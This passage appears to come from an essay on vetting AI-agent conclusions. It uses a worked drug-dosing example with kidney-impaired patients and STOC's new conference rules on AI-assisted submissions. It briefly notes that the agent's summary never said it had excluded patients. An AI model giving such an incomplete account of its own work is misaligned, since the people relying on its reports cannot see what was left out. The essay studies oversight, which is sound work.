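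Adding a different kind of check is usually more worthwhile than adding another reviewer. For example, blood samples from new patients don't depend on what any AI system learned from a textbook.

### The trial the agent never saw

The company has a sixth trial that the agent has never had access to, with 40 patients who have moderate kidney impairment and 200 with healthy kidneys. Before anyone opens the results, the company files its prediction that the exposure ratio will be 1.28, along with a requirement that the ratio's 90% confidence interval stay below 1.5. The limit is 1.5 because an earlier trial found that patients on one and a half times the usual dose fainted no more often than the others.

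The measured ratio is 1.31. Drug levels vary by about 40% between patients, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.385 on a logarithmic scale. The standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is then:

0.385 × √(1/40 + 1/200) ≈ 0.067

The 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors either way, from 1.17 to 1.46. The agent's conclusion has passed, and the prediction was close.

With only ten impaired patients, the same ratio would have had an interval from about 1.07 to 1.61. That would also have been a failure, but the right response would have been to study more patients. An interval entirely above 1.5 would have shown that the conclusion was wrong, and the company should have dropped it.

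### Which patients the result covers

As in the fixed-dose example from ICH, the patients at the extremes matter most, which for Drug C means those with the weakest kidneys. The company divides the patients with moderately impaired kidneys in the sixth trial into two groups.

| Kidney function (mL/min) | Patients | Exposure ratio | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45–59 | 34 | 1.29 | 1.15–1.45 |
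| 30–44 | 6 | 1.45 | 1.12–1.89 |

The good overall result came almost entirely from patients near the mild end of the range. For the others, the interval extends well past 1.5. The five pooled trials have the same weakness because they also recruited few patients with function below 45.

Physiology might fill the gap. If the kidneys normally remove a share f of the drug and a patient has a fraction k of healthy kidney function left, the exposure ratio should be about:

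1 / [f × k + (1 − f)]

Urine measurements put f between 0.4 and 0.5. For a patient with a kidney function of 30, k is 0.3, so the ratio is between 1.39 and 1.54. That range is too wide for the formula to settle the question. The formula also assumes that the liver works normally.

The unstated fourth claim is also still weak. The patients who took the higher dose safely had healthy kidneys. In the pooled trials, 4% of patients with impaired kidneys fainted, compared with 3% of the others. The difference could be due to chance, but the data are also compatible with three extra patients in every hundred fainting.

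### Five ways to respond

The company now has good evidence for patients aged 45 to 59 but not for those aged 30 to 44. In its draft guidance, the FDA lists five possible outcomes when a company or the agency finds that a model is not credible enough for its risk. Each would affect Drug C differently.

The company could **add other evidence** by measuring drug levels in 50 more patients with a function of 30 to 44. If the true ratio is 1.35, comparing them with the 200 healthy patients it already has would give an interval of about 1.22 to 1.49, just inside the limit. The decision would then rest mainly on measurements, which would reduce the agent's influence. This is the most convincing option and probably the slowest.

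**Check more rigorously or add data.** More checking of the code wouldn't help, since the code isn't the problem. More data could help if a hospital already has blood levels from such patients and will share them. The company would add those records to the agent's model and then need a new test, because the sixth trial is no longer unseen.

**Adding controls.** Doctors could start these patients on the usual dose, measure their blood pressure after a week and reduce the dose if the pressure has fallen too far. This works because low blood pressure is easy to measure and usually comes before fainting.

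One option is to switch to a physiologically based model, which would represent the kidneys and liver separately instead of fitting a trend to the pooled patients. At present it would be no better than the formula, because nobody knows whether f is 0.4 or 0.5. A careful urine study in healthy volunteers could narrow that down without exposing any kidney patients to risk.

**Rejecting or narrowing the use.** The company could claim "no dose change" only for patients between 45 and 59, and recommend two-thirds of the usual dose for those between 30 and 44. Reducing the dose can also do harm by leaving blood pressure untreated. But if the true ratio is within the measured interval, two-thirds of the dose would give average exposure between about 74% and 126% of normal.

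That last calculation makes the choice fairly easy. The company narrows the claim. It also recommends a blood-pressure check after a week for everyone with moderate impairment, because of the doubt about sensitivity. It can run the larger study later if the lower dose proves inconvenient.

The company's record of testing the agent's conclusion should show that the overall result met the limit but the result for the group with the weakest kidneys did not. ICH allows that a model may miss some of its criteria and still be useful, but the company has to assess what the miss means and justify going ahead. A named pharmacologist signs the record.

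### When there aren't enough people to check

Suppose all this took 60 hours of expert work. Vetting all 1,000 of the agent's claims this way would take 60,000 hours, or about a year of work for 30 people.

Theoretical computer scientists already have this problem. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) is one of their leading conferences, and a committee of 99 members chooses its papers. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, the 2025 and 2026 conferences each received about 800 submissions. The committee guessed that 2027 would bring 1,200 to 1,600, and perhaps many more without new rules. In November 2026 the public list of STOC submissions had 1,665 papers. If three members read each paper, each member would have about 50 to read, up from about 24.

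The committee blames AI tools, which let people solve important problems without understanding them. It worries about too many papers to discuss properly, mediocre work from people who don't know the field's standards, and speakers who can't answer basic questions about their own results.

STOC's new rules are an experiment. No one may be an author on more than five submissions, and all authors must be human, give their names and take responsibility for the contents. Submissions are public, partly so that reviewers can use language models on them without breaking confidentiality. Authors and reviewers may both use AI, but they have to disclose how.

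Every paper also needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author, visible on screen, explains the work. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* let authors use AI to prepare their slides but not to give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. The organisers treat a paper without a video as withdrawn.

The limit of five papers per author can't have done much to hold down the total, which exceeded the committee's range, because a thousand people could still submit one or two each. ICLR, a machine-learning conference, allows 20 papers per author, but only one from anybody who has never published at a major conference in the field. That rule is stricter on newcomers, including good ones. The STOC committee reports that ICLR received 60,000 submissions for 2027, up from 20,000 the year before.

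The video requirement is the cleverer rule because the author does most of the work. If one member watched each video, the committee would spend about 700 hours in total, or seven hours per member. Reading 1,665 technical papers would take far longer.

In *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences*, Feige (2026) expects AI tools to make reviewing faster and better. But if an author and a reviewer consult the same model, or two models with the same blind spots, the paper has had fewer independent checks than it seems. The STOC committee sensibly tells reviewers to use language models to support their own judgement, not to replace it.

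### Spreading effort by risk, or requiring understanding

Medical regulators require more checking when the risk is higher. The STOC committee instead asks for evidence that an author understands the work. Anyone with more AI-generated conclusions than their reviewers can check has to decide how much to rely on each approach.

The best argument for going by risk is that most conclusions don't deserve much attention. Suppose the company has 2,000 hours of expert time for the 1,000 claims. Divided equally, that is two hours each, which is too little to find the excluded patients in Drug C's data. The company could instead divide the time like this:

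| Risk | Claims | Hours per claim | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 20 | 60 | 1,200 |
| Medium | 180 | 4 | 720 |
| Low | 800 | 0.1 | 80 |

Six minutes is too little time to check a claim properly, so it would be better to spend the last 80 hours on a random sample of 80 low-risk claims. If none contained an error, the company could be 95% confident that fewer than 4% of the low-risk claims did.

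Understanding a result is also less necessary than it may seem. In *Reading Messy Proofs*, Fortnow (2026) recalls giving up on fully understanding several famous theorems and trusting the authors and other readers instead. Even a correct proof may be nearly unreadable. OpenAI released an AI-written proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a major problem about the limits of approximate computation, with a Lean certificate. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards such a proof for years, told Aaronson that the paper was impossible to read without AI help. Requiring an author to understand a result before anyone may use it would delay the use of this proof, which a computer has already checked.

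Someone who understands a result can also find problems that aren't on any checklist. As a graduate student in 1985, Fortnow worked through every step of a difficult proof by Johan Håstad without grasping the idea behind it. When Fortnow began presenting the details to an adviser, the adviser asked for the intuition instead, and Fortnow had none to offer. A reader like that can vouch for each line but may not notice when somebody applies the theorem where it doesn't hold. Similarly, a statistician could rerun the Drug C code perfectly and never wonder which patients had the weakest kidneys.

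Judging a result by risk also requires knowing what it will be used for. The company knows that its conclusion will change a label. But when a theorem reaches the STOC committee, usually nobody has decided to rely on it for anything, so nearly all the papers would get the same low risk rating, which wouldn't help the committee choose among them. A conference can therefore reasonably ask for understanding, whether or not that is reasonable to ask of a drug company.

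A video is weak evidence of understanding, though, because an author can rehearse a script that an AI system wrote. Live questions are harder to prepare for. A group of theory faculty has urged hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards and to test the candidate's understanding of them more thoroughly, for example in a blackboard talk. Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, mildly endorses this advice and also suggests that an AI system could interview candidates about their research, but doubts that departments would be comfortable with that.

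For a company, I would use risk to decide which conclusions need someone who understands them. An hour of live questions on each of the 20 high-risk claims would take the questioner only 20 hours. For Drug C, a good question would be why so many of the excluded patients had poor kidney function. A scientist who had read only the agent's summary wouldn't know that the agent had excluded anyone.
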